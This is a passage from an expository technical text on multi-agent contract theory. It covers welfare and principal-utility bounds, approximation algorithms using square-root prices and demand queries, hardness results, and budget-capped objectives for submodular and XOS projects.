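In this version, however, the principal hires all ten agents, as the planner would, because 0.55 is the most she can get. No welfare is lost, even though the gap between welfare and her utility is very large. A large gap means only that she gains little from creating the welfare, so a small gain elsewhere can be enough to make her give it up.

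Suppose an eleventh agent can add 1 to the project at a cost of 0.01, whoever else works. He needs 1 percent of the value, so the principal cannot combine him with any of the others, who already need 99.5 percent. She keeps 0.99 if she hires him alone, more than the 0.55 she gets from the other ten, so she hires only him and welfare is 0.99 instead of 90.1.

### Agents with many actions

The constant bounds assume that each agent either works or shirks. Dütting and colleagues study agents who can each do any combination of tasks from their own list. They describe their bound on unconstrained welfare as logarithmic in the size of the action space, but the action space here contains every combination of tasks. Twenty tasks make more than a million combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 20. The bound is therefore linear in the number of tasks. If there are m tasks in total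 and the project is subadditive, then

unconstrained welfare ≤ m × best principal's utility.

For one agent with twenty tasks, this is still a large improvement over the older bound, which counts every combination of tasks as a separate action and so allows a factor of more than a million.

The proof for one agent calculates the highest welfare by raising his share from 0 to 1. Each small increase in the share raises his utility by the size of the increase times the project's value at that share. His utility is 0 at a share of 0 and equals the highest welfare at a share of 1, so these gains in utility add up to the highest welfare.

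In the earlier example, the three tasks add 30, 20 and 50 to the project's value, and the agent takes them on once its share reaches 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5, respectively. The agent does the task worth 30 at every share from 1/3 to 1, so that task contributes 30 × 2/3 = 20 to welfare. The other two contribute 20 × 1/2 = 10 and 50 × 1/5 = 10, which brings the total to 40, the highest possible welfare.

If the principal stops at the share where the agent takes on a new task, she keeps at least that task's contribution to welfare, because she keeps the same fraction of a value that includes the task. Welfare is the sum of the m tasks' contributions, and she can keep at least the largest of them, so she can keep at least 1/m of welfare. In the example, she can keep 25, which is more than a third of 40. When tasks overlap, their separate contributions add up to at least the highest welfare, because the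 project is subadditive.

With several agents, the principal can get the same guarantee by hiring only one of them. Suppose the best plan has a welfare of 60 and gives two tasks to Gail and four to Hugo. If each did their part alone, the two parts would create welfare adding up to at least 60. If Gail's part creates at least 20, the principal can hire only Gail and keep at least half of that, or 10. Otherwise Hugo's part creates more than 40, and the principal can hire only Hugo and keep at least a quarter of that. In both cases the principal keeps at least 10, a sixth of the best plan's welfare. For submodular projects, Dütting and colleagues also find a contract that gives the principal at least a constant fraction of 1/m of the welfare in every equilibrium. For subadditive projects, the ratio can be worse if the agents settle on a bad equilibrium.

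The bound of m is tight even for one agent. In the earlier project where each action is worth ten times as much as the one before, the principal keeps 1 whichever action she aims for, and the highest welfare with four actions is 3.7. That project is submodular because doing two actions is worth only as much as doing the more valuable one. With only one agent, the unconstrained maximum welfare is also feasible, so the bound of 5 for submodular projects fails once an agent has many actions.

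Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions*, make no assumption about how contributions combine and ask when a linear contract can still leave the principal with most of the welfare. They compare n agents with one imaginary agent who does everyone's work at n times the cost. Any pay that would lead the imaginary agent to choose a plan also supports that plan among the real agents if they split the pay equally, because comparing an n-th of the pay with one's own cost leads to the same decision as comparing all of the pay with n times that cost.

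Suppose the principal gives away a total share s in equal parts. The imaginary agent picks the plan with the highest value of s × project value − n × cost, which is also the plan with the highest welfare if every cost were n/s times as large. The principal keeps 1 − s of the value, so

principal's utility ≥ (1 − s) × (highest welfare if every cost were n/s times as large).

If effort costs very little, s can be small, and multiplying the costs by n/s barely changes welfare. Cacciamani and colleagues express this through β, the highest ratio of cost to welfare among all the plans the agents could follow. With the best choice of s, which is √(βn), their bound guarantees the principal a fraction

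(1 − √(βn))²

of the highest welfare, provided that βn is less than 1. With ten agents and a β of one thousandth, she gives away 10 percent and keeps at least 81 percent of the highest welfare. If β is one hundredth, the guarantee falls to 47 percent, and at one tenth it disappears.

This condition is demanding because it applies to every plan, including wasteful ones. The project worth k² + k with a cost of 2 fails it, since one agent working alone creates no welfare. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the principal cannot, in general, secure a constant fraction of welfare. Some of the shortfall comes from their assumption that she cannot randomise her instructions and payments. In their model, randomising sometimes lets her earn arbitrarily more.

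### Why auctions are different

The corresponding ratio in an auction compares welfare with the seller's revenue. Aharoni and colleagues call the constant gap for XOS projects surprising because revenue usually falls well short of welfare.

Suppose a seller has one item and one potential buyer, and knows only that for any amount v between 1 and 1,000, the item is worth at least v to the buyer with probability 1/v. If the seller asks for 10, the buyer accepts one time in ten, and if the seller asks for 100, one time in a hundred. Any price in this range brings in 1 on average. But the item is worth 1 + ln(1,000), or about 7.9, to the buyer on average, so giving it away would create welfare of almost eight times the seller's revenue. If the range extended to a million, the ratio would be 14.8, and it grows without limit as the range extends further. The ratio is much smaller when very high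 values are not possible. If the item is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 100, a price of 50 brings in 25 on average, half the item's average value.

The seller has to set one price for a buyer who might value the item at 1 or at 1,000. This resembles the problem of a principal whose single agent has many actions, where every share can also earn the principal the same amount. A principal whose agents only work or shirk is in a better position because she knows each agent's cost and contribution and can set a separate share for each. In an XOS project, she can also reduce the rents by hiring a smaller team while keeping at least a constant fraction of the welfare.

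## Algorithms that find a team with high welfare

A planner who can look up the value of any team could find the best feasible one by checking them all. But n agents form 2^n teams, so a hundred agents form about 10^30, far more than any computer could check. Checking one team is easy, because its minimum shares depend only on its value and its value without each member in turn. The hard part is deciding which teams to check. Researchers look for algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

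Writing down f would take 2^n numbers, so an algorithm has to learn about f through queries. A value query specifies a team and returns its value. A demand query specifies a price for every agent and returns the team that maximizes value minus the sum of its members' prices. In the hospital's project, where Ada adds 50 and Ben adds 25, a demand query at a price of 30 each returns Ada alone.

If every agent's price equals his cost, a demand query returns the team with the highest unconstrained welfare. Dütting and colleagues describe this as the choice the principal would make if she did the work herself. But the query does not account for free-riding. For the ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 9, it returns all ten, who would need shares totalling 900 percent of the project's value to have an incentive to work. The planner therefore needs prices that steer the query towards teams the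 project can pay for.

### Using an algorithm built for the principal

Algorithms for the principal's utility existed before anyone designed one for welfare, and a planner can use them whenever the welfare–utility gap is bounded. Suppose an algorithm has an approximation factor of r, so that its team always leaves the principal at least 1/r of her best utility. The team's welfare is at least her utility, and her best utility is at least the best feasible welfare divided by the gap. So

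welfare of the team ≥ best feasible welfare ÷ (r × gap).

The algorithm's approximation factor is multiplied by the gap, so the resulting guarantee can be very weak. For XOS projects, Dütting and colleagues gave an algorithm with a factor of 258, and the gap is at most 188, so Aharoni and colleagues get a factor of 48,504.

Real results should be much better than that, because the worst case for the algorithm and the worst case for the gap need not occur in the same project. But the indirect route can lose welfare even when the algorithm is exact. With ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1, an exact algorithm for the principal's utility picks five agents, which gives half of the possible welfare.

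Aharoni and colleagues avoid the multiplication by comparing their algorithm's team directly with the planner's best team. This gives a factor of 188 for welfare in XOS projects. The algorithm also improves the factor for the principal's utility from 258 to 188, since her best utility never exceeds the best welfare. Its central idea, from Dütting and colleagues, is a demand query with prices based on the square root of each agent's cost.

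### Why the price is a square root

Suppose each agent's price is

price = √(cost × x),

where x is a number that the algorithm chooses. Suppose also that the algorithm has found a team U in which everyone's marginal contribution is at least his price. Then his minimum share satisfies

share = cost ÷ contribution ≤ cost ÷ price = price ÷ x ≤ contribution ÷ x.

In an XOS project, the marginal contributions of a team's members never add up to more than the team's value. Adding up the shares therefore gives

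total share ≤ f(U) ÷ x.

A team worth half of x needs at most 50 percent of the project's value, however many members it has. A price proportional to cost would not guarantee this limit. If every agent had to contribute at least four times their cost, each would need at most 25 percent, but ten agents together could need 250 percent. With the square-root price, an agent who needs a larger share must contribute more, and the total of these contributions is limited by what the team produces.

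The prices must also be low enough that good teams remain attractive. This is where feasibility helps. An agent's cost equals his share times his contribution, so √cost is √share × √contribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then says that for any feasible team S,

(sum of √cost)² ≤ total share × sum of contributions ≤ f(S).

For the ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1, the square roots of the costs add up to 10, which equals √100. If each agent's cost is 9, they add up to 30, so the full team correctly fails the test.

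Let y be a guess at the value of the planner's best team, no higher than the true value, and set each agent's price to ½√(cost × y). By the inequality above, the prices of the best team's members add up to at most half of its value, so buying that team would leave a surplus of at least half its value. The demand query returns a team with the largest surplus, so the team it returns must be worth at least half as much as the planner's best team.

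### The steps of the XOS algorithm

1. Guess the target value y. Begin with the welfare of the best single agent and raise the guess by a small factor each time, up to the value of everyone working. One of the guesses will be just below the value of the planner's best team.
2. Set aside every agent who would produce more than about 1 percent of y by working alone.
3. Charge each remaining agent ½√(cost × y) and make a demand query.
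4. Remove agents from the returned team until its value is at most about 3.7 percent of y.
5. After trying every guess, compare the resulting teams with each agent working alone, and pick the one that leaves the principal the most.

In step 5 a planner could instead pick the feasible team with the highest welfare, which is at least as good for her.

Step 4 is necessary because the demand query might return a team worth far more than y. The total share is at most f(U) ÷ x, so a team that is too valuable for its prices may be infeasible. Removing agents can lower the contributions of those who stay if the project is XOS, as in the film-makers' case, but not if it is submodular.

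Dütting and colleagues solve this by always removing the agent whose contribution has fallen by the largest fraction since the original team. Suppose they do this until the team has lost half of its value. At least one of the removed agents must still have been contributing at least half of his original amount when he left, because otherwise the total loss would have been less than half. His contribution had fallen by the largest fraction at that point, so all the others were also contributing at least half of their original amounts. The algorithm returns the team as it was just before he left.

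Everyone in the final team therefore contributes at least half of his price, and this determines how high the price must be. Aharoni and colleagues use two constants. The trimmed team is worth at most A × y ÷ m, and its total share should be at most 1/m. By the argument above, with x = m × f(U), it is enough that every agent contributes at least √(cost × m × f(U)). Since f(U) is at most A × y ÷ m, this is at most √(cost × A × y). Trimming can halve a contribution, so the price has to be twice as high:

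price = 2√(cost × A × y).

If the demand query is exact, A is 1/16 and the price is ½√(cost × y), as in step 3. The proof by Aharoni and colleagues uses this form, but their pseudocode uses √(cost × m × A × y), which is the same only if m is 4. They set m to 1.707 to get the factor of 188, which would make the pseudocode price about a third lower. The argument would then show only that the total share is at most 137 percent, so the form in the proof is the one to use.

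With m = 1.707, the principal pays the trimmed team at most 59 percent of the project's value and keeps at least 41 percent. The team is worth at least 1.3 percent of y, so she keeps at least about 1/187 of y. Small losses elsewhere in the proof raise the factor to 188.

The agents from step 2 need separate treatment because trimming removes one agent at a time, and removing an agent who produces a large part of y could take the team's value far below the target. But such an agent may be good enough alone. If he needs to be paid less than about half of what he produces by himself, the principal keeps at least about 0.53 percent of y by hiring only him.

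If he needs more than that, nobody else in the planner's team can, because the team's shares add up to at most 100 percent. If he alone creates at least 1/188 of the team's welfare, the algorithm can hire just him. Otherwise, the others create nearly all of it, and the proof applies the argument to them with a lower guess.

The guarantee is for the worst case, and trimming can lose most of the welfare even in an ordinary project. Suppose a thousand agents each add 1 at a cost of 0.001. The shares they need total exactly 100 percent, so the planner can hire everyone and create a welfare of 999. When y is 1,000, each agent's price is ½√(0.001 × 1,000) = 0.5, so the demand query returns all thousand. Trimming then leaves between 19 and 36 of them, for a welfare of at most 36. The planner could add agents back for as long as the team remained feasible, which here would restore all thousand. The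 proof doesn't need this step, so its factor doesn't account for it.

Demand queries can be hard to answer in practice. For submodular projects, a known procedure uses only value queries to find an approximate answer, which is a team whose value minus its members' prices is at least 63 percent of any other team's value minus the full prices of that other team's members. Aharoni and colleagues adjust their constants for these less accurate answers and get a factor of 468 for welfare with value queries alone. The previous factor for the principal's utility was about 643.

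### Better factors for submodular projects

In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) reduced the principal's factor for submodular projects from 258 to 3.287 with both kinds of query, and from about 643 to 6.128 with value queries alone. The guaranteed factors exceed these numbers by an arbitrarily small amount, and making that amount smaller lengthens the running time. They still use square-root prices, but lose much less at each step.

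Because agents in a submodular project never contribute less when colleagues leave, there is no need to double the price to allow for trimming. With prices of √(cost × x), the principal keeps at least

(1 − f(U) ÷ x) × f(U),

which is highest, at x/4, when the team is worth half of x. Feldman and colleagues remove agents one by one and choose the team whose value comes closest to x/2. They also try many values of x, and many cut-offs for deciding which agents are too expensive to include, where the earlier algorithm fixed the cut-off at half. In the project with a thousand agents, a value of x just under 1,000 leads to a team of about 500, which is the principal's best.

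The paper is about the principal's utility, but the welfare–utility gap of 5 for submodular projects extends its results to welfare. Multiplying gives factors of

5 × 3.287 ≈ 16.4 with both kinds of query, and
5 × 6.128 ≈ 30.6 with value queries alone.

These are far better than 188 and 468. If the true gap is 4, the lowest value still possible, they would fall to about 13.1 and 24.5.

A direct calculation improves the bound further, because the argument for square-root prices needs only a feasible team for comparison, and the planner's best team can be used. Let x be the value of that team, and suppose that none of its members would need more than half of what he produces alone. Let M be the highest utility that the algorithm finds for the principal, including from single agents. Each member produces at most 2M alone, since the principal could hire only him and keep at least half. Removing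 members one at a time therefore reaches a value within M of the target x/2, and missing the target lowers the principal's utility by at most M²/x. She keeps at least x/4 − M²/x. Since this cannot exceed M, x is at most 4.83M.

This holds for every x at which the demand query returns a team worth at least x/2. The prices of the planner's team add up to at most √(f × x), so it is enough that

f − √(f × x) ≥ x/2,

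which is true when x is up to 0.536 times f. So f is at most 4.83M ÷ 0.536, or about 9M. If one member does need more than half, the same steps give a smaller factor. With value queries alone, the corresponding factor is about 19. By this calculation, the algorithm by Feldman and colleagues already guarantees about a ninth of the best feasible welfare, without going through the gap at all.

These improvements don't cover XOS projects in general, where removing agents can lower the contributions of those who stay. The factor for XOS projects is still 188.

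### Aiming at welfare directly

For some kinds of project, a planner can do much better with an algorithm designed for welfare. The simplest are additive projects, where each agent needs a fixed minimum share and adds a fixed amount to welfare. The planner then looks for the team that adds the most welfare with shares totaling at most 100 percent.

This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, with the shares as the weights. In the earlier example with Dana, Eli and Fay, whose shares add up to 110 percent, the planner picks Dana and Eli.

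Any knapsack problem in which each item weighs less than the bag's capacity can be turned into an additive project, so finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. But a planner can get as close to the optimum as she likes by rounding each agent's welfare contribution down to a multiple of some small amount, then finding the smallest total share that reaches each possible rounded total. Finer rounding gives a better answer but takes longer. The running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, so this is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). Dütting and colleagues give an FPTAS for the principal's utility that rounds the agents' values instead.

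The knapsack approach also works if there are limits on who can usefully work together. Suppose a clinic can use at most three nurses and two doctors, and anyone beyond that adds nothing. Feldman and colleagues study a general class of such projects, called weighted matroid rank functions. Agents who fit within the limits each contribute a fixed amount, so their shares are fixed too. The principal doesn't know what total share to promise, so the algorithm tries a range of totals and, for each one, uses a known method to find the most valuable team that stays within both the limits and the total. A planner could run that method just once, with a total of 100 percent and each agent's welfare contribution in place of his value.

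When agents are identical, only the size of the team matters, so a planner can find the best feasible size exactly with n queries, f(1) through f(n). This is fast for a thousand agents. Aharoni and colleagues consider much larger pools, such as crowdsourcing platforms, where the number of queries should grow only like log n.

For submodular projects with identical agents, this is enough to find the exact optimum. Teams are feasible up to some size, and welfare rises up to some size and then falls. The planner can find both sizes by binary search and hire the smaller number of agents. In the earlier project, where k agents produce 20k − k² at a cost of 1 each, the tenth agent adds no welfare and teams larger than seven are infeasible, so she hires seven. With a million agents, each search would take about 20 steps.

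The principal can't rely on the same method, because her utility may fall and then rise again as the team grows. Suppose that each of the first two agents adds 10, each later agent adds 5, and effort costs 0.47. She keeps 18.12 with two agents, 17.95 with three and 18.72 with four, while welfare rises with each added agent. The third agent lowers the first two agents' marginal contributions from 10 to 5, which doubles their shares. The fourth leaves each agent's share unchanged and adds more value than the principal pays out in additional shares.

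For XOS projects with identical agents, Aharoni and colleagues find a team with about half of the best feasible welfare. In such a project no agent in a team of k adds more than a k-th of its value, so a team can only be feasible if

f(k) ≥ cost × k².

If a size passes this test, every smaller size does too, so binary search finds the largest size that passes, K. No feasible team is worth more than f(K), but K itself might not be feasible. If a team of k is infeasible, each agent adds less than cost × k, so removing one loses less than that. Going down from K to the largest feasible size therefore loses less than cost × (1 + 2 + … + K), which is about cost × K²/2, or at most about half of f(K). The resulting team is worth at least about half of f(K), and if it is large, its total cost of effort is small by comparison. A further binary search finds a team with this guarantee without trying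 every size.

No algorithm that skips most of the sizes can beat this factor of 2. In the example that proves it, a single agent produces a little over n², a team of nearly n produces about twice as much, and the cost is set so that every team of two or more is just short of feasible. Aharoni and colleagues then raise the value of one secret size near n by a tiny amount, which makes that team feasible. An algorithm that doesn't query the secret size can't detect the change, so it has to choose the single agent.

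### Limits on fast algorithms

Some limits proved for the principal's utility also apply to welfare, but others disappear. The best-known limit on welfare comes from Aharoni and colleagues, who showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm using value queries can guarantee an approximation factor below e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for submodular projects.

The proof uses projects in which each agent can complete 1/k of the work and some agents' parts overlap. The costs are set so that at most k agents are affordable, and only if their parts don't overlap. In some of these projects, k agents can complete all of the work. In others, any k agents complete at most about 63 percent. It is NP-hard to tell these two cases apart, which gives the factor of about 1.58 (1 ÷ 0.63).

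Researchers proved the other limits in the table for the principal's utility. The last column shows what happens if a planner maximises welfare in the same projects used in the proof, which can be worked out from the projects' values and costs.

| Projects | Limit on the principal's utility | Welfare in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | No factor below about 1.03, even with demand queries | Easy: any team of the right size |
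| Workers matched to jobs | No scheme gets arbitrarily close, unless P = NP | Easy: any one of many equally good teams |
| Fixed contributions with limits | No FPTAS | Easy: add agents in order of welfare |
| Ultra | No factor smaller than exponential in n | Easy: any team of the right size |
| Subadditive | No factor better than about √n | Just as hard |

In the submodular example by Dütting and colleagues, all teams of size k produce the same value at the same cost. One secret group of k agents has slightly higher marginal contributions, so the principal can motivate it with about 21 percent of the value, compared with about 25 percent for a typical team. The principal wants the secret group but can't find it. Payments don't affect welfare, so a planner who maximizes welfare can choose any k agents.

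The second row concerns projects where each worker can do certain jobs and the project's value is the value of the best assignment of workers to jobs. Feldman and colleagues show that some of these are hard because one worker's departure can set off a chain of reassignments, which makes marginal contributions difficult to control. But in the projects they construct, the best teams all have the same value and cost and differ only in the shares they need.

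The difference is most extreme for ultra projects, which allow some complementarity between agents. Suppose there are twenty agents whose effort costs 50 ÷ 11 each, or about 4.55, and any eleven of them produce 72.7. In a typical team of eleven, each agent adds 50 and needs a share of one eleventh, so the shares total 100 percent and the principal gets nothing. But one group of ten, unknown to the principal, produces slightly less than the others, so anyone who joins it adds slightly more than 50. The shares in a team of eleven that includes this group total only 99.6 percent, and the principal keeps 0.29. To find such a team, she would have to search 184,756 groups of ten, and with a hundred agents there would be about 10^29 groups of fifty. The planner gets a welfare of 22.7 from any eleven agents.

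The existing proofs don't rule out near-exact algorithms for welfare, but that doesn't show that welfare is easy to maximize in general for these classes of project. A planner would need separate proofs or algorithms to settle the question.

The limit for subadditive projects applies to both welfare and the principal's utility. Dütting and colleagues construct a project with one hidden good team, made up of just over half of the agents. With 10,000 agents, the hidden team is worth 105, and each member adds 2 at a cost of 0.0002. In any other team of more than a hundred agents, the members contribute so little that the shares needed to motivate them add up to more than 100 percent. Smaller teams are worth at most about 5. Both the planner and the principal therefore need to find the hidden team, and no polynomial number of value or demand queries is likely to reveal it. Hiring the best single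 agent gives an approximation factor of n for either objective, so the best possible factor for subadditive projects is between √n and n.

Surprisingly, changing the project's values in this example by at most 3 percent would make it submodular, and there are good algorithms for submodular projects. Such small changes matter because shares depend on the differences between values. If the hidden team's value fell from 105 to 104, each member would add 1 instead of 2, their shares would double, and the team would no longer be feasible. All of these guarantees assume exact answers to value queries, so a planner who can only estimate the values of teams should be cautious about them.

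Demand queries are essential for XOS projects. According to Dütting and colleagues, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger proved in 2024 that no polynomial-time algorithm using only value queries can guarantee the principal a factor better than about n^(1/6). For supermodular projects, others have shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP. Aharoni and colleagues note that further lower bounds from these papers can be translated to welfare.

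### Why near-exact algorithms don't carry over

The welfare–utility gap lets a planner use constant-factor algorithms for the principal's utility to approximate the best welfare, but it doesn't guarantee welfare within 1 percent of the optimum. If an algorithm gets within 1 percent of the principal's best utility, its welfare is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.01 times the gap. With the ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1, even the principal's exact optimum creates only half of the possible welfare.

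An algorithm for welfare can do even worse on the principal's utility. In the same project, the exact welfare optimum hires everyone and leaves the principal with nothing, so the algorithm gives her no guarantee unless it also limits the total share paid to the agents.

A limit on how well fast algorithms can approximate welfare implies a weaker limit for the principal's utility. An algorithm that approximates her utility within a factor of r gives the planner one that approximates welfare within r times the gap. So if no fast algorithm for welfare can beat a factor of H, none for her utility can beat H divided by the gap. For submodular projects, the welfare limit of 1.58 is smaller than the gap, so this argument gives no useful limit for the principal's utility.

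### If the agents settle on another equilibrium

The factors above assume that the agents play the equilibrium in which exactly the chosen team works. A 2025 robustness theorem by Dütting, Ezra and others shows that for submodular projects the principal can secure a constant fraction of her best utility in every equilibrium. Welfare in an equilibrium is never less than her utility, and the best welfare is at most a constant factor larger than her best utility, so a planner can also secure a constant fraction of the best welfare.

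A short calculation shows why this works when nobody randomises. Take a team S and give each member twice his minimum share. Suppose the agents settle on an equilibrium in which only some of them, W, work. A member who shirks must expect too little from working, and with a doubled share this means that he would add at most half of his marginal contribution to S. When agents add less to larger teams, the shirkers together would add no more than the sum of what each would add alone. That sum is at most half of the contributions to S, and hence at most half of f(S). So

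f(S) − f(W) ≤ f(S)/2,

and W produces at least half as much as S.

If the shares for S total at most 25 percent, doubling them brings the total to at most 50 percent. The principal then keeps at least a quarter of f(S) in every such equilibrium, and welfare is at least as high as what the principal keeps. Square-root prices can produce such a team because their total share is at most f(U) ÷ x, and the algorithm can stop removing agents when f(U) is about a quarter of x.

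For XOS projects, no contract can offer this protection. Suppose a hundred people can each write either a chapter worth 1 for a joint book or a short report worth 2 on its own, and the publisher releases the better of the two. Each person's effort costs 0.005. If everyone works on the book, it is worth 100 and each writer adds 1, so the writers need only 50 percent of its value in total, and welfare is 99.5.

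But if only one person works, a second would add nothing, because two chapters are worth no more than the report, so no share gives the second person a reason to start. Whatever shares the planner offers, there is an equilibrium in which at most one person works and the project is worth at most 2. With a thousand writers, the book would be worth 1,000 and this equilibrium still at most 2, so the loss grows without limit as the number of writers grows. The factor of 188 for XOS projects therefore depends on whether the planner can get everyone to expect the others to work.

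## Budgets, output and other objectives

The algorithms above let the principal promise the agents up to 100 percent of the project's value, but many principals cannot give away that much. A startup that pays its engineers in equity has to keep some of the company for its investors, and a hospital usually has a limited amount to spend on labelling. The simplest way to model such a budget is to cap the agents' total share at B, where B is 100 percent in the ordinary problem.

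The ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1 need 10 percent each, so a 30 percent cap allows at most three of them. The table gives the best result for each of three goals, where output means the project value alone.

| Cap on total share | Best output | Best welfare | Principal's best utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 63 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 30% | 30 | 27 | 21 |
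| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The principal never wants more than five agents, so she loses nothing until the cap falls below 50 percent. From there down, all three goals lead to the same team. Something similar holds in every project. A team within the cap leaves the principal at least 1 − B of its value, so, as Aharoni and colleagues observe,

(1 − B) × output ≤ principal's utility ≤ welfare ≤ output.

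If the total share paid to the agents is capped at 30 percent, output, welfare and the principal's utility differ by at most a factor of 1.43 for any team. They can differ by a large factor only when the total share is allowed to get close to 100 percent.

### Output as a goal

Output can be high even when welfare and the principal's utility are zero. For example, an agent who can produce 1 at a cost of 1 will work for a share of 100 percent. Output is then 1, but welfare is 0 because the cost equals the output, and the principal keeps 0. The ratio of best output to best welfare therefore has no upper limit, even with one agent.

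This can lead a planner who maximises output to choose a team with almost no welfare over a much better one. Suppose an eleventh agent joins the ten and can add 1,000 at a cost of 999. He needs 99.9 percent of the value, which leaves too little to hire anyone else. Hiring him alone gives an output of 1,000 and a welfare of 1, while hiring the other ten gives an output of 100 and a welfare of 90.

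Output and welfare differ this much only when one agent contributes most of the output. Each member's cost is his minimum share times his marginal contribution, so a feasible team's total cost is at most the largest single contribution. If nobody contributes more than half of the output, welfare is at least half of the output.

Output is also easier to approximate than welfare. For XOS projects with demand queries, Aharoni and colleagues get a factor of 48 for output and 188 for welfare. The factor for output is smaller because the team they look for doesn't have to leave anything for the principal. For submodular projects with value queries alone, the factors are about 121 for output and 468 for welfare.

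These factors hold for every cap when output is the only objective, because rescaling the costs converts one cap into another. With a 30 percent cap, for example, dividing every cost by 0.3 also divides every minimum share by 0.3 and leaves each team's output unchanged. A team therefore fits under the 30 percent cap in the original project exactly when it fits under a 100 percent cap in the rescaled one. This argument fails for welfare and the principal's utility because both depend on the costs.

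A limit on money works a little differently from a limit on shares. If the principal of the ten agents can spend 40 on average, she can hire six of them for 36, while a 40 percent cap on shares would let her hire only four. Aharoni and colleagues guess the best output and convert the budget into a share of it. If the guess is 60, a budget of 40 becomes a cap of two thirds.

### Objectives that are equally hard to approximate

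Feldman and colleagues prove a much more general connection in *Budget-Feasible Contracts*. A fast algorithm that approximates one objective under one cap within a constant factor, for all XOS projects, yields a fast constant-factor algorithm for any other objective in a broad class, under any other cap up to 100 percent.

The class is called BEST, for "beyond standard". An objective φ gives each team S a number φ(S), and it belongs to the class if it meets two conditions:

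principal's utility from S ≤ φ(S) ≤ f(S), and

φ(S) ≤ f(S without i) + φ(i alone), for every member i.

For projects without complements, output, welfare and the principal's utility all meet both conditions, and so does any weighted average of them. The average of welfare and the principal's utility gives the principal's gains full weight and the agents' gains half weight, which might suit a public body that owns the project. The agents' combined utility fails the first condition, because when one of the ten agents works alone, he earns no rent while the principal keeps 9.

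The second condition limits the value an objective can assign to a single agent. Without it, if an agent adds 1,000 at a cost of 999, an objective could assign him a value of only 1 when he works alone but 1,000 when anyone else joins him.

The proof deals with such agents first. An agent is light if he would need at most half of the value when working alone, and heavy otherwise. A feasible team has at most one heavy agent, because without complements nobody adds more to a team than he would produce alone. Nobody therefore needs a smaller share in a team than alone, and two heavy agents would together need more than 100 percent. By the second condition, the best team is worth at most the output of its light members plus what its heavy member achieves by himself. The best single agent can be found by checking each one, so the remaining problem is to get a high output from light agents.

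The next step is to shrink a team in a submodular project so that it costs less but keeps much of its output. If one member gets more than a third of the total pay, he forms one part and the others, who get less than two thirds, form the other. If nobody does, members join a group one at a time until the group gets more than a third. The group had at most a third before the last member joined, and he gets at most a third, so the group gets at most two thirds and the people left over get less than two thirds. The more productive of the two parts produces at least half of the team's output. It is either a single agent or a group that needs at most two thirds of the original pay, because members of a submodular project never need larger shares when colleagues leave.

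A planner who wants high welfare under a 30 percent cap, but only has an algorithm for the principal's utility without a cap, can now proceed as follows.

1. Set aside the heavy agents and divide everyone else's cost by 0.3.
2. Run the algorithm on this rescaled project. The team it returns needs at most 30 percent at the true costs.
3. Shrink that team as above.
4. Compare the result with every agent who fits under the cap alone, including the heavy ones, and keep the best.

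Step 2 gives a high output because of the shrinking argument. The light team with the highest output could shrink until it produces half of that output and is paid two thirds of what it produces. The principal would keep the remaining third, which is a sixth of the highest output. Her best utility in the rescaled project is therefore at least that much, unless a single agent already produces half of the highest output, and step 4 covers that case. Step 3 then guarantees that the principal keeps at least a third of what the final team produces. Any objective considered here is at least her utility, so the final team does well on it too.

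If the original algorithm has a factor of γ, the new one has a factor of at most 36γ + 1 for submodular projects. The best factor for the principal's utility, 3.287, becomes about 119. The loss is much larger for XOS projects, because the proof has to remove more people to keep the remaining shares low. The published constants multiply to about 800, but both reductions use a quarter where the shrinking lemma for XOS projects guarantees only an eighth, so the product should be about 3,200. A factor of 188 would then become about 600,000.

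Under a low cap, a direct method is preferable to such a guarantee. If the cap is 30 percent, any team within it has welfare of at least 70 percent of its output, so the output algorithm's factor of 48 gives a factor of about 69 for welfare.

The theorem is mainly useful for determining which problems have constant-factor algorithms. It also extends impossibility results from one objective to another. No fast algorithm that uses only value queries can approximate the principal's utility within a constant factor in XOS projects, so the same is true for every other BEST objective, under any cap.

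Even when objectives are equivalent in this sense, a team that is good for one may not be good for another. The example with the eleventh agent shows why the procedure has to change the costs, drop some agents and compare the result with others. The objectives' best values can also differ greatly, since the best output can be 1 when the best welfare is 0. A near-exact algorithm for one objective still doesn't give a near-exact algorithm for another.

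### The price of frugality

How much does a lower cap cost? Feldman and colleagues define the price of frugality as the best result under a cap of B divided by the best result under a smaller cap b, in the worst case. They assume that each agent alone would fit under the smaller cap, since otherwise the principal might be unable to hire anyone. For XOS projects and any BEST objective, the price is of the order of

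min(B/b, n).

Cutting the cap to a tenth therefore lowers the best result by a factor of roughly ten at most, up to a constant.

For output and welfare in submodular projects, they show that lowering the cap on total payments from B to b shrinks the best result, in the worst case, by a factor of exactly 2B/b rounded up, minus 1, or n, the number of agents, if that is smaller. Suppose four agents each add 25 to output at a cost of 6.25, so that each must be paid 25 percent of the output to work. With a cap of 100 percent, the planner hires all four, for an output of 100 and a welfare of 75. With a cap of 40 percent, she can hire only one, for an output of 25 and a welfare of 18.75. Both fall by a factor of 4, which matches the formula, since 2 ÷ 0.4 is 5 and 5 minus 1 is 4.

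Lowering the cap even slightly can halve output if it excludes an agent. Two agents who need 50 percent each fit under a cap of 100 percent, but only one fits under a cap of 99 percent, and output halves. A slight reduction can't cut output by more than half in a submodular project, but it can in an XOS project. Suppose two agents can each contribute 40 to a joint plan at a cost of 20, and a third can, at no cost, either contribute 20 to that plan or produce 40 alone. All three together produce 100, and the first two need 50 percent each. If the cap is slightly below 100 percent, no pair fits under it. The first two still need 50 percent each without the third. Paired with the third, either of them would add only 20 to the 40 the third produces alone, and so would need 100 percent. Only one agent can therefore work, and output falls to 40.

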